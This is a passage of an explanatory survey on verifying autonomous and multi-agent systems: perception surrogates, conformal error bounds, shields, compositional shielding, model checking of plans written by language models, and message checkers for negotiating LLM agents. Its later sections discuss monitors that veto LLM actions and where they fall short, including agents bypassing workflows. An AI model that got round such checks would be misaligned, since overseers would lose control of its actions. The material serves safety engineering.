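| Pedestrian, two starting points | 0.7 | 526.3 | 666.7 | 120 min |

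Only the game with the less accurate network finished before the two-hour limit, because it had fewer reachable regions. This pursuer often mistakes which cell it is in, and its available moves depend on the cell it perceives, so it never visits some parts of the square. The evader goes to a corner that the pursuer doesn't visit and stays there. A value of about 35 is as good for the pursuer as catching the evader immediately in about one game out of three and never in the others. The result shows how much an opponent can gain from a perception error it knows about.

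The pedestrian results prove little about safety, although they look close to perfect. According to the paper, a crash has a reward of −200 and everything else has a reward of 0, yet all the bounds are positive, and 666.7 equals 200/(1 − 0.7). The implementation apparently adds 200 to every reward, so that a value of 666.7 means no crash ever happens. If so, the lower bound for one starting point guarantees that the expected discounted penalty is at most about 46. Each step lasts about 0.3 seconds. A crash at step 2 adds 200 × 0.7² = 98 to the penalty, so the probability of a crash by then is at most 46/98, or 47 percent. By step 4 the limit is 96 percent, and after that the bound no longer limits the probability of a crash.

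In simulations with the computed strategies, the vehicle stopped in time in many cases, but when the network recognised the pedestrian's intention late, Yan and colleagues could not always find a safe strategy. They attribute the long running times to the large number of linear programs and to the operations on polyhedra. A 2024 follow-up computes strategies while the game is being played.

### How these guarantees differ from exact proofs

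A zero-sum value, like an exact proof, holds against every opponent the model allows. But the value is an average, while an exact proof covers every path, including very unlikely ones. In the car-following game, a gap between 4 and 5 gives the follower a 50 percent chance that the next gap is right, so the follower will fail about half the time even if it plays perfectly.

An equilibrium gives an agent no protection if the others deviate from it. In the best equilibrium for the three cars, car 1 proceeds because it expects car 2 to yield. If car 2 proceeds anyway, car 1 loses 1,000 instead of earning 5. Car 1 could have limited its loss to at most 10 by always yielding, whatever the others did.

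Equilibria also depend on every agent's exact rewards, which a designer may have to guess. Kwiatkowska and colleagues changed one number to represent a reckless driver in car 2, who loses only 4.5 if all three cars proceed and collide. In the best Nash equilibrium, cars 1 and 3 now yield and car 2 goes first. If car 1 doesn't know what kind of driver is in car 2, it can't tell which equilibrium to follow.

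A designer can use both kinds of analysis on the same system. After a game solver computes a good strategy, the designer writes every action the strategy uses with positive probability into the agent's protocol. An exact tool can then check the protocol. If the solver assumed full observability, the designer must simplify the strategy to fit what the agent perceives before writing the protocol.

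## Proofs about a simplified copy of a learned component

Exact solvers and game solvers both require the percept that the network returns in each state. This is feasible if the inputs are a few numbers, such as an altitude and two climb rates, but not if the input is a camera image. A colour image of 360 by 200 pixels has 216,000 numbers, and the same scene looks different in rain, in low sun or through a dirty lens. Nobody can write down the set of all images that show a car 40 metres ahead, so a verifier has no set of inputs to start from.

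Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) explain in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* why it is difficult to model the camera too. Models based on optics can't easily account for effects such as unexpected reflections of a laser scanner's beam. A second network could learn to generate the images, but verification tools scale poorly to individual pixels in a closed loop, and it is unclear how well the generated images match real ones.

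Size is a separate obstacle. VENMAS already had difficulty verifying four steps with networks of a few hundred nodes, and learned policies can be far larger. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) advises against verifying a large pretrained model directly and recommends concentrating proofs on the components whose correctness people can specify and check.

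For verification, researchers therefore replace the network, or the camera and network together, with a simpler model called a surrogate. The surrogate may be a table of misreading rates, a bound on the size of misreadings, or a decision tree that imitates the network.

### A table of misreading rates

Boeing has developed an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading, and a controller steers accordingly. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) treated the camera and TaxiNet as a single component that turns a true position into an estimated one. They sorted distances into five classes and headings into three, then counted TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 labelled images.

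| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row's total gives a rate. For example, the network classifies an aircraft heading right as heading left 10.7 percent of the time. These rates, together with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's motion, form a Markov chain, a model in which every possible next step has a known probability. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, can calculate the probability that the aircraft ends up more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns by more than 35 degrees. The table's size depends on the number of classes, not on the size of the network. PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds for a horizon of 30 steps.

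The first two moves can be worked out by hand from the published model. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line and heads straight. TaxiNet correctly estimates both the distance and the heading with probability 0.57, and the controller makes an unnecessary turn with probability 0.39. The probability of an unnecessary right turn is 0.27, and this turn leaves the aircraft to the right of the line and heading right. From there the controller turns right again with probability about 0.037, mainly because TaxiNet may misread the heading as left. The model counts a second right turn as exceeding 35 degrees, so the probability of this failure within two moves is about 1 percent.

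The true probability may differ, because the rates come from a finite sample. TaxiNet never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 images, but the true rate of this error could still be as high as 0.14 percent (at the 95 percent confidence level). Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for their results, but they ignored transitions that never occurred in the data, and calculations for horizons of more than four steps exceeded their two-hour limit.

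The chain also treats misreadings at different steps as independent. But if low sun causes a misreading, the sun will probably still be low in the next image. With independent misreadings, the chance that TaxiNet reads a right heading as left three times in a row is 0.107³, or about 0.1 percent. If the cause persists, the chance could be close to 10.7 percent.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the finite sample by giving every rate an interval. For the rate at which a right heading is read as left, a 95 percent interval would run from about 9 to 12 percent. The model checker then uses the most harmful rates that the intervals allow. This guarantees, with a certain confidence in the data, that the probability of a safe run is at least a certain value.

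### A bound on the size of misreadings

In the car-following example, the loop is sensitive to small perception errors. The follower brakes if its percept is at most 2, which corresponds to a gap of at most 5. Suppose the percept can be wrong by up to 0.5 in either direction. At a gap of 4.6, the correct percept is 1.6, but the network may return 2.1, which would make the follower speed up. If the leader slows down at the same moment, the gap shrinks to 2.6. From a gap just above 4.5, it can shrink to nearly 2.5. The earlier proof that the gap never falls below 3 assumed exact percepts, so it no longer applies.

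A weaker proof is still possible. The follower always brakes at gaps up to 4.5, always speeds up at gaps above 5.5, and may do either in between. Every gap above 2.5 and up to 6.5 therefore leads to another gap in that range, so the range is an invariant. A designer who needs a gap of 3 can change the rule to brake at any percept up to 2.5. The follower then speeds up only at true gaps above 5, and the gap stays above 3 despite the misreadings.

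This argument needs a bound on the perception error, which nobody can prove for a camera. Conformal prediction provides a bound that holds with a stated probability:

1. Record a number of runs, and note the largest perception error in each.
2. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
3. For 99 runs and a probability of 95 percent, use the 95th smallest error as the bound.

If a new run comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks among theirs. The probability that this error is within the bound is therefore at least 95 percent, whatever the distribution of the errors. Because the bound is based on the largest error in each run, it covers all the steps of a run together, even if one misreading makes the next more likely.

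An error bound with a failure probability of at most α requires at least 1/α − 1 runs, because with fewer runs even the largest recorded error is not a valid bound. A failure probability of one in a million therefore requires at least 999,999 runs.

Using a single error bound for all states can also make the proven result weaker than necessary. In the car example, errors matter only at gaps near 5. Suppose the percept is wrong by at most 0.1 at gaps between 4 and 6 and by up to 1 elsewhere. The gap then stays above 2.9, but a proof that used the bound of 1 everywhere could show only that it stays above 2. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) divides the states into regions and calculates a separate bound for each. The regions share the permitted failure probability, which totaled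 5 percent in the paper's experiments.

Geng and colleagues pass these bounds to Verisig, a reachability tool. A run can leave the resulting enclosure only if some error exceeds its bound, which happens in at most 5 percent of runs. The enclosure therefore contains the whole run with probability at least 95 percent.

They tested the method on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must drive back and forth to climb a hill, and a network estimates the car's position from blurred images. They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps and set half of them aside for testing. With seven regions, the widths of the enclosures added up to 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best result from an earlier method that varies the bound over time. Verification took 256 hours instead of 48. In the test, 95.2 percent of the runs stayed within the error bounds.

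The other test also had only one vehicle, a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using a laser scanner. Verisig showed that, if the errors stay within their bounds, the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls for 50 steps. The earlier method gave 20 centimetres, and both methods took around 200 hours.

A 95 percent guarantee is modest for a system in regular use. If the racing car took the corner a hundred times a day, its perception errors could exceed the bounds on an average of five runs a day. The proof would not cover those runs, though the car would not necessarily crash.

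### Decision trees that imitate a policy

A bound on misreadings doesn't help if the large network is the policy itself. To verify drones that coordinate through learned messages, Farooq and Iqbal replaced each drone's policy with a decision tree, which selects an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the nearest target is within three cells.

Their drones move on a 20-by-20 grid and have up to 200 steps to capture three targets. Each drone sends one of 128 possible messages to the others within 8 cells. Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 decisions of the neural policies and trained the trees to reproduce them. In the five-drone team, each tree is up to 15 questions deep and contains about 1,800 questions. On new data, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9 percent of the time. Trees that used only the drones' raw observations matched the networks 78.2 percent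 of the time, so most of the improvement came from features that Farooq and Iqbal designed by hand, such as the distance to the nearest target.

A joint model of five trees would still be too large for PRISM, so they checked the ten pairs of drones separately. In each check, the other drones behaved randomly, with probabilities estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. The probability of any collision is at most the sum of the probabilities for the ten pairs, which was 0.3 percent, below the threshold of 1 percent. The trees met all five safety thresholds and eleven of the thirteen other requirements. One requirement they missed was a probability of at least 50 percent of capturing all three targets. They reached 43.8 percent.

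To check whether these results hold for the original networks, Farooq and Iqbal simulated the networks in 10,000 episodes. Collisions occurred in 0.2 percent of them. For the three safety properties they compared, the trees and the networks differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The difference was larger for capturing all the targets, which the networks did in 48.2 percent of episodes.

This check is statistical because it estimates the networks' behaviour from a sample of episodes with random starting positions. About 20 of the 10,000 episodes contained a collision, which makes a true rate above 1 percent very unlikely. But the sample can't rule out a rare starting position from which the networks always cause a collision.

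Farooq and Iqbal also give an upper bound on the collision probability, assuming that every disagreement between the tree and the network could cause a collision. If they disagree on 2.1 percent of decisions and an episode has 200 steps, the bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that this is useless, since no probability exceeds 1. The bound would fall below 1 percent only if the tree differed from the network on fewer than about one decision in 29,000.

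The evidence that the original drones rarely collide therefore comes from the simulation, which would support that claim even without the trees. An engineer can still use the trees to see which questions lead to a dangerous action, or to recalculate the collision probability with PRISM for other starting positions. But the engineer would need to run another simulation before applying any new result about the trees to the networks.

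The pairwise method also becomes weaker as teams grow. For seven drones, the probabilities for the 21 pairs added up to 0.41 percent. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that each pair's probability could be wrong by 0.08 percentage points, or 1.68 points in total. That error could raise the sum to about 2.1 percent, although they write that it would still be well below 1 percent. For ten drones, which form 45 pairs, a probability of 0.03 percent per pair adds up to 1.35 percent.

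### Contracts between the network and the loop

The proof for the car with imprecise percepts has two parts. One shows that the gap stays above 2.5 if the percept is never wrong by more than 0.5, and the other has to show that the network is that accurate. Peper and colleagues describe this division as assume-guarantee reasoning. A perception contract is an accuracy requirement that is sufficient for the loop's safety proof. An engineer who retrains the network only has to recheck the contract, because the loop proof remains valid. In a system with several agents, each network can have its own contract, while the loop proof covers how the agents affect one another.

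*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the network is the controller. A car drives along a road 6 metres wide in a crosswind that changes by at most 1 per time step. Its sensor measures the distance from the middle of the road with an error of at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and returns c, a change in the car's sideways velocity. The contract requires c + 2x − y to be between −1.25 and 1.25 whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25.

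These numbers are exactly what the loop proof needs. From the equations of motion, the car's next position is

(c + 2x − y) + (change in wind) − 2 × (error in x) + (error in y).

The contract keeps the first bracket below 1.25 in size, the wind adds at most 1, and the sensor errors add at most 0.75. The total is below 3, so the car is still on the road. Its next reading is within 3.25, so the same argument applies to the following step. Checking the network once therefore proves safety for all time. If the sensor error could be 0.5, the errors could total 1.5, which would leave only 0.5 for the network.

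Daggitt and colleagues prove the part of the proof about the loop for every controller that meets the contract. They use Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs written by people. A specialised network verifier checks whether the actual network meets the contract. They report that the largest networks verified entirely in proof assistants like Agda have a few hundred nodes, far fewer than specialised verifiers can handle.

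### From metres to network inputs

Combining the two proofs takes care because the contract is in metres and the network's inputs are not. Before a reading r reaches the network, the software converts it to (r + 4)/8, so the range from −3.25 to 3.25 metres becomes 0.094 to 0.906. Running the verifier on inputs from −3.25 to 3.25 without this conversion would give a correct answer about the wrong property, because those inputs correspond to positions from −30 to 22 metres.

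Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the symbolic part with proofs about the network the "embedding gap". Engineers usually write the same requirement three times, for the training software, the network verifier and the proof assistant, and have to judge informally whether the versions agree. In the Vehicle language, they write the requirement once in meaningful units, along with the conversion between those units and the numbers the network uses, and Vehicle's compiler produces all three versions.

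This works only if someone can write the conversion as a formula. For a camera, the formula would have to turn a position into an image, which is the problem that led to surrogates. A camera-based car could still use Vehicle for its controller, but the contract for its perception network would have to be based on data.

### Does the result apply to the original network?

These theorems are about a table, an error bound or a tree, but the real system runs the network, so they may not apply to it. One way to address this is to measure the difference between the two and include it in the conclusion. Geng and colleagues do this most directly, because an error in metres can go straight into the calculation of reachable states, but their conclusion then holds for 95 percent of runs instead of all of them.

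The reply is weaker for the drones, because the agreement rate doesn't show where the disagreements occur. With five drones and 200 steps, a disagreement rate of 2.1 percent means about 21 disagreements in a full-length episode. Farooq and Iqbal found that only 7 percent of disagreements happened within two cells of another drone, which helps explain why the collision rates are so similar. A useful bound would need to limit disagreements in those dangerous states, much as Geng and colleagues use separate bounds for separate regions. Farooq and Iqbal suggest using intervals for the estimated behaviour of neighbouring drones, which they expect would raise the collision bound from 0.3 to about 0.8 percent. These intervals would not account for disagreements between the trees and the networks.

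### When conditions differ from the data

A measured error rate applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the distribution of images never changes. *When Environments Shift* (2026) states that the guarantees of conformal prediction "collapse" once the distribution shifts. Geng and colleagues trained their Mountain Car network on clear images. Their guarantee also covers blurred images, because they included those when calculating the bounds, but it wouldn't cover fog.

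The designer can also cause such a shift. If the follower brakes at percepts up to 2.5 instead of 2, it will spend more time at larger gaps, where its network may be less accurate. Geng and colleagues assume that the recorded runs used the same controller as the system they verify, so a designer who changes the braking rule must record new runs.

With several agents, a change in one agent's behaviour can invalidate a bound measured for another. If the lead cars in the recordings all braked gently, the data contain few images of a car that suddenly looms ahead. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026), which uses conformal prediction for robots that interact with other agents, warns that its guarantees may fail when the interaction shifts the distribution. The collision probability for the drones applies to drones that start at random positions across the grid, and could be different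 if they all started close together.

One response is to adapt the bounds. The method in *When Environments Shift* observes a quantity such as the current traffic density and uses a learned model to generate artificial data for that value. It then calculates new bounds, with an allowance for the difference between artificial and real data. The method worked in simulation under several kinds of shift, but it assumes that the observed quantity captures what has changed.

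Peper and colleagues instead test whether the old model still fits. They collect runs in the new environment and calculate, for each state, the probability that the new misreading rates lie within the old intervals. If this probability is high in every state, the old safety result carries over with that confidence. In practice, they report the median over all states, because states with little data would otherwise dominate. But the median can be high even if the fit is poor in almost half of the states, possibly including those where a misreading is most dangerous.

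Zheng and colleagues propose a contract that allows for such failures. The perception component should report "unknown" when its assumptions no longer hold or the uncertainty is too great, so that the rest of the system doesn't treat a guess as a fact.

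## Checking decisions as they are made, including those of language models

Some networks are too large, or change too often, for any of the proofs described so far. Large language models, which generate text and increasingly plan what other software does, have billions of adjustable numbers, and developers replace them every few months. An alternative is to leave the network unverified and have a small symbolic program accept, correct or refuse each action the network proposes. Only the program needs a proof, and that proof stays valid when developers replace the network.

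### Shields

A checker that refuses only actions that break a rule immediately often acts too late. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second towards a stationary lorry and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. If the lorry is 30 metres away and the car holds its speed for another second, only 20 metres remain and the car can't stop in time. The checker must therefore make the car brake at 30 metres, even though holding its speed would break no rule during that second.

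A shield is a checker that looks ahead in this way. It blocks every action after which the agent might no longer be able to prevent a violation. To build one, an algorithm needs a formal model of the environment with finitely many states:

1. Start with all the states that meet the safety requirement.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

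In each remaining state, the shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to lead back into the set. In the car-following example, where the gap must be at least 3, braking never narrows the gap, so every gap of 3 or more remains in the set. Speeding up can narrow the gap by 2 if the leader slows down at the same time, so the shield permits speeding up only at gaps of 5 or more. The remaining set is then an inductive invariant, whatever actions the network proposes.

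This proof assumes nothing about the network that chooses the actions, so it holds for any network. It does assume that the formal model is correct and that the shield receives the true state. If a perception network measures the gap, the shield needs a safety margin for measurement errors, and for a camera the evidence for that margin is statistical.

Zheng and colleagues recommend a related design, the Simplex architecture, for systems that include language models. A monitor switches from the learned controller to a simpler, verified one when it detects unsafe behaviour. The monitor must switch while the verified controller can still prevent a violation, so it needs the same kind of look-ahead.

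### From one agent to several

When several agents act at once, the safety of one agent's action can depend on what the others do. A central shield accounts for this by checking joint actions, but it has to communicate with every agent, and the computation needed to construct it grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, compared the time needed to compute central and separate shields for a line of cars. In the full line of ten, the environment drives the front car and learned agents drive the other nine. Every second, each car chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 metres per second squared, which gives the nine agents 19,683 joint actions. Every gap between cars must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. For three cars, the computation of a central shield was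 less than 3 percent complete when they stopped it after 12 hours. With the maximum gap reduced to 50 metres, it took 78 minutes, compared with 3 seconds for separate shields.

Separate shields need assumptions about the other cars. A car can't stop the car behind from hitting it, and in the model a collision stops both cars, after which neither can control its distance from the car in front. A shield that has to allow for this can't guarantee anything. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let each shield assume that the car behind will not cause a crash. The last car's shield doesn't need this assumption because there is no car behind it. It guarantees that the last car won't hit the next one, whose shield relies on that guarantee, and so on up the line. Since all nine cars have the same kind of view, they can use copies of a single shield, which took 6.5 seconds to compute.

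The cars then learned to keep their gaps small. The cost of a run is the sum of all the gaps over 100 seconds.

| Drivers | Shield | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among permitted actions | yes | 71,871 |
| Trained one after another, lowest cost | yes | 26,435 |
| Trained with MAPPO, a standard multi-agent method, lowest cost | no | 16,854 |

If the gaps are added once a second, the cars trained with shields kept an average gap of about 29 metres, and those trained without shields kept about 19 metres. The unshielded cars kept smaller gaps by risking a crash, and many of their other training runs had costs above 100,000, mainly because of penalties for safety violations. Brorholt and colleagues observed no violations with shields.

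The guarantee depends on all nine cars having a shield. If a person took over one of them, the guarantee would no longer hold for the car ahead of it. The model also limits the front car's braking to 2 metres per second squared, and real cars can brake several times as hard.

Brorholt and colleagues wrote the guarantees by hand and had to order the agents so that each relies only on earlier ones. Such an order can be too restrictive, as a small example in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) helps to show. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, which we can think of as waiting or entering a crossing, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. If each shield must be safe whatever the other agent does, both agents always have to wait. If the second agent promises to wait, the first can enter.

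Adalat and colleagues allow such promises to depend on one another. To avoid circular reasoning, in which each agent's promise is justified only by the other's, they check all the promises together. Their algorithm keeps a state only if every agent has at least one permitted action there and every combination of permitted actions preserves all the promises. In their largest test cases, a search covered up to 12,001 sets of promises and certified up to 390. The agents then tried certified sets during training to find one that earned a high reward.

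Each agent must also be able to work out its permitted actions from what it observes. A perception network that misreads the state could therefore give an agent the wrong list of actions, even though the proof about the promises is correct.

### Checking a plan written in words

Language models are weak planners on their own and benefit from external planning support, according to research cited by Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*. One form of support is to check the whole plan before any agent carries it out:

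1. The language model writes a plan in words.
2. A translator turns the plan into a transition system (states and the possible steps between them) and the requirements into temporal formulas.
3. A model checker tests whether every path through the system satisfies the formulas.
4. If one doesn't, the checker's counterexample goes back to the language model, which revises the plan.

Suppose robots A and B must each fetch a parcel from a loading bay at the end of a corridor that has room for only one robot. The language model writes: "A goes to the bay. B follows once A has left the corridor. Each robot returns when it has its parcel." The requirement is G ¬(A in corridor ∧ B in corridor). The model checker finds a path on which A reaches the bay, B enters the corridor, and A starts back while B is still there. If the language model adds that A must wait for B in the bay, the checker finds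 another violation, because both robots can then start back together.

*VeriPlan* (2025) applies model checking to plans that language models write for ordinary users. Its translator uses templates to turn users' rules into temporal constraints, and users can adjust how strictly the rules apply. The templates restrict which rules users can express, but also reduce the ways a translation can go wrong. The evaluation had only 12 participants and a limited set of scenarios, so it can show whether people find the tool useful but not how often it would mistranslate rules in general use.

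A successful check proves that the translated plan satisfies the translated requirements. It doesn't show that the language model will write a correct plan next time, that the translation is faithful, or that the real corridor matches the model. For example, if the real bay has room for only one robot, a plan that makes A wait there for B will fail even though the proof is correct.

### Errors in translating language into logic

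Even a short instruction can translate into several formulas. "B follows once A has left the corridor" could mean that B may enter whenever A is not in the corridor, including while A is in the bay, or that B must wait until A has come back. Both translations are reasonable, and model checking can't determine which one the user meant.

"B waits until A returns" is ambiguous in another way. The ordinary "until" operator requires A to return at some point. A weaker version also lets B wait forever if A never returns. If a translator uses the weaker version, a plan in which neither robot delivers anything would satisfy the requirement.

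These errors accumulate over a long list of requirements. If each of ten rules has a 95 percent chance of being translated correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is about 60 percent.

A negotiation experiment shows how much a translator can distort a result. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), pairs of language-model agents bargained in free text, and a keyword program decided whether they had reached an agreement. For one language model, an early version of the program recorded agreement in 70 percent of trials. After the researchers corrected the program and ran the trials again, it recorded agreement in 90 percent, or 27 out of 30. They read the other three conversations and found that two had ended in clear agreements, which the program missed because one agent never used the word "ACCEPT" and another did not put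 it on a line of its own. In a separate auction experiment, a similar program took the first number in an answer as the bid instead of the last, which made an honest bidder look dishonest.

These figures are for a simple keyword program rather than a translator into temporal logic, so the error rates don't apply to plan checking. But a plan checker has the same problem, because a wrong translation changes the verdict even when the checker works perfectly.

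Zheng and colleagues want independent checks on any specification that a language model writes, including whether it is well formed, whether anything can satisfy it, whether it can be traced to a requirement, and whether it agrees with the system's observed behaviour. The first two checks would find a garbled or contradictory formula but would accept both readings of the corridor rule. A person could tell the two readings apart by looking at a run that one formula allows and the other forbids. Independence matters because if the same language model writes the plan and the formula, one misunderstanding can affect both, and the plan will pass.

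### Strategies that a language model proposes

The translation problem is smaller if the task is written in formal notation from the start. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) give a language model a finite model of several agents, a goal, and the group of agents that should reach it. The language model must propose a strategy that lets the group reach the goal whatever the other agents do. The strategy must be a short list of rules for each agent, such as "if the door is open, enter; otherwise wait".

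Finding such a strategy is difficult because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the permitted length of the rules. Checking a given strategy is much easier because a model checker can delete every action that the strategy rules out and test what remains. A language model is useful for proposing strategies even though it makes mistakes, because the model checker, VITAMIN, rejects any strategy that doesn't work. The language model then tries again, using an explanation of the failure.

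Aruta and colleagues built 4,211 test problems and report results for 1,411 of them. The language model's final proposal was wrong in 41 cases, and in 72 it found no strategy although one might exist, so its accuracy was 92 percent. They excluded another 51 cases in which the answer exceeded a length limit. Counting those as failures would lower the accuracy to about 89 percent.

The accuracy figure measures the language model's usefulness, not the safety of the accepted strategies. Every accepted strategy has passed the model checker, so it works in the formal model unless VITAMIN has a fault. If the language model finds no strategy, one may still exist. Aruta and colleagues report that their method handled a problem with 50 states and 11 cooperating agents in about 200 seconds, while an older tool timed out at 14 states. The comparison favours the new method because the older tool searches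 exhaustively and can therefore also show when no strategy exists within the permitted length.

### Workflows and values in Lean

Engineers can also prove properties of the procedure that agents follow, whatever plan the agents make. Suppose one agent drafts a payment, another reviews it and a third sends it. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, an engineer can define these stages and the permitted moves between them, then prove that no payment reaches "sent" without passing through "approved". The proof shows that each move preserves this property, so it covers any number of drafts and revisions. However, if the reviewer is a language model, it may still approve a fraudulent payment. The proof also doesn't cover software that lets an agent bypass the workflow.

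*VACS* (2026) uses a constraint language based on Lean to build shields for several reasoning agents. Designers write a formal constraint for each value that an agent should respect. If messages from the other agents meet agreed conditions, each shield guarantees that its agent's actions meet the constraints. The guarantee covers only rounds in which all the agents act in step, so it wouldn't apply to agents that reply whenever they are ready.

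In *VACS*, each agent also has a profile that gives a weight to every value, and the shield enforces only the constraints whose weight is above a threshold. This avoids unnecessary restrictions, but if an agent's profile gave little weight to privacy, its shield wouldn't protect privacy. The proof would still be correct, because it covers only the constraints that the shield enforces.

### Message rules for negotiating agents

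A checker can also intercept and inspect the messages that agents send each other. Albayaydh and Zhao designed one for Agent2Agent, a Google standard that lets agents delegate tasks to one another and negotiate. Their bargaining rules require, for example, that each offer has the next turn number and that nobody changes the deadline. If a message breaks a rule, the checker returns it to the sender. It forwards valid messages that look like mistakes, with a warning attached.

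In the basic bargaining task, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent values A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other has the opposite preferences. The best deal gives each agent all of the good it prefers, for a total value of 400. An equal split gives 300, or 75 percent efficiency. The researchers ran 30 trials per condition with each of two language models. The efficiencies in the table are averages over the trials that ended in a recorded agreement.

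| Language model | Condition | Recorded agreements | Efficiency | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | free text | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | message rules, no checker | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | message rules and checker | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | free text | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | message rules, no checker | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
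| Llama 4 Scout | message rules and checker | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

Albayaydh and Zhao consider the drop in variation their most robust finding. The drop is clear for the smaller language model, but for the larger one it is small enough to be due to chance. The checker barely changed average efficiency, which is unsurprising because none of its rules requires a deal to be good. Most of the averages are not far above the efficiency of an equal split.

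Their auction experiment tests the theorem that, when the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, no bidder can do better than to bid what the item is worth to it. The three bidders valued the item at amounts such as 40, 65 and 90. With both language models, the bidder who valued the item most won all 30 trials. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, but Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. All of these were enough to beat a rival who bid 65, but against one who bid 80, a bid of 75 would have lost an item worth 90. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a language model will follow the best strategy. The message checker can't detect when a bid differs from the item's value to the bidder, because it has no access to that value.

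As Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge, their checker tests individual messages and proves nothing about all the ways in which a negotiation could develop.

### A developer's account of its own system

Companies are also building systems on this principle. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) is the company MSBAI's description of its own system for engineering and operations. Learned components propose actions, a rules engine can veto any action that breaks a hard limit, and validated physics software makes the final decision. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a second learned model would be a poor judge because it often misses the same errors as the first.

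They report that, on 100 unfamiliar aircraft shapes, their workflow raised the share of airflow simulations that reached a stable result from under 1 percent to 74 percent. This is the developer's own figure, and it measures usefulness, not safety. If its data are accurate, a rules engine of this kind can ensure that every action it checks respects the written limits, but it can't protect against a danger that nobody has expressed as a limit. Grosvenor and colleagues describe several parts of their planned reactor-control application as research targets.

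### Safe but blocked

These checkers can stop agents from doing something wrong, but none can ensure that the agents finish their task. Suppose that, after several counterexamples, the language model gives the two robots these rules: "A leaves the bay only after B has arrived. B enters the corridor only after A has returned." A drives to the bay and waits for B to arrive, while B waits at the start for A to return. The plan passes the safety check because the robots never meet in the corridor, but no parcel ever arrives.

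A shield can't solve this, because no wait, however long, proves that the parcels will never arrive. It could block actions that make the goal permanently unreachable, but it would still allow another step of waiting whenever the goal remained reachable afterwards.

Adalat and colleagues met this problem in a simulation in which two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. Until it reaches the goal, the runner must always have a way back. Separate shields have to allow for a holder stepping off its plate at any moment, so they keep the runner out of the doorways, which keeps it safe but prevents it from reaching the goal. If the holders promise to stay on their plates, the runner's shield can let it through, but its learned policy still has to choose to cross.

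In the warehouse simulation, ordinary separate shields could leave a robot with no permitted action, because no action was safe against everything the other robot might do. Certified promises prevent this by requiring that every agent have at least one permitted action, but that action may be to wait.

A deadline makes a goal easier to enforce. The goal "both robots are back within 20 steps" can fail only at a definite moment, so a shield can block a delay that would make the deadline impossible to meet. But choosing the deadline is difficult, because a short one may rule out safe plans and a long one permits long waits.

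If there is no deadline, a proof that the robots finish can use a number that measures the remaining work. Here it is the number of corridor trips left, which starts at 4, two for each robot. If A goes and returns before B sets out, there is always a robot that may start the next trip until all the trips are done. Each trip reduces the number by one, so it eventually reaches 0. Under the two overcautious rules, it stops at 3. The proof also has to assume that a robot will eventually start a trip it is allowed to make. If a language model decides when the robots move, a checker that can only refuse actions can't guarantee this. The designer would have to let a verified component start the trip.
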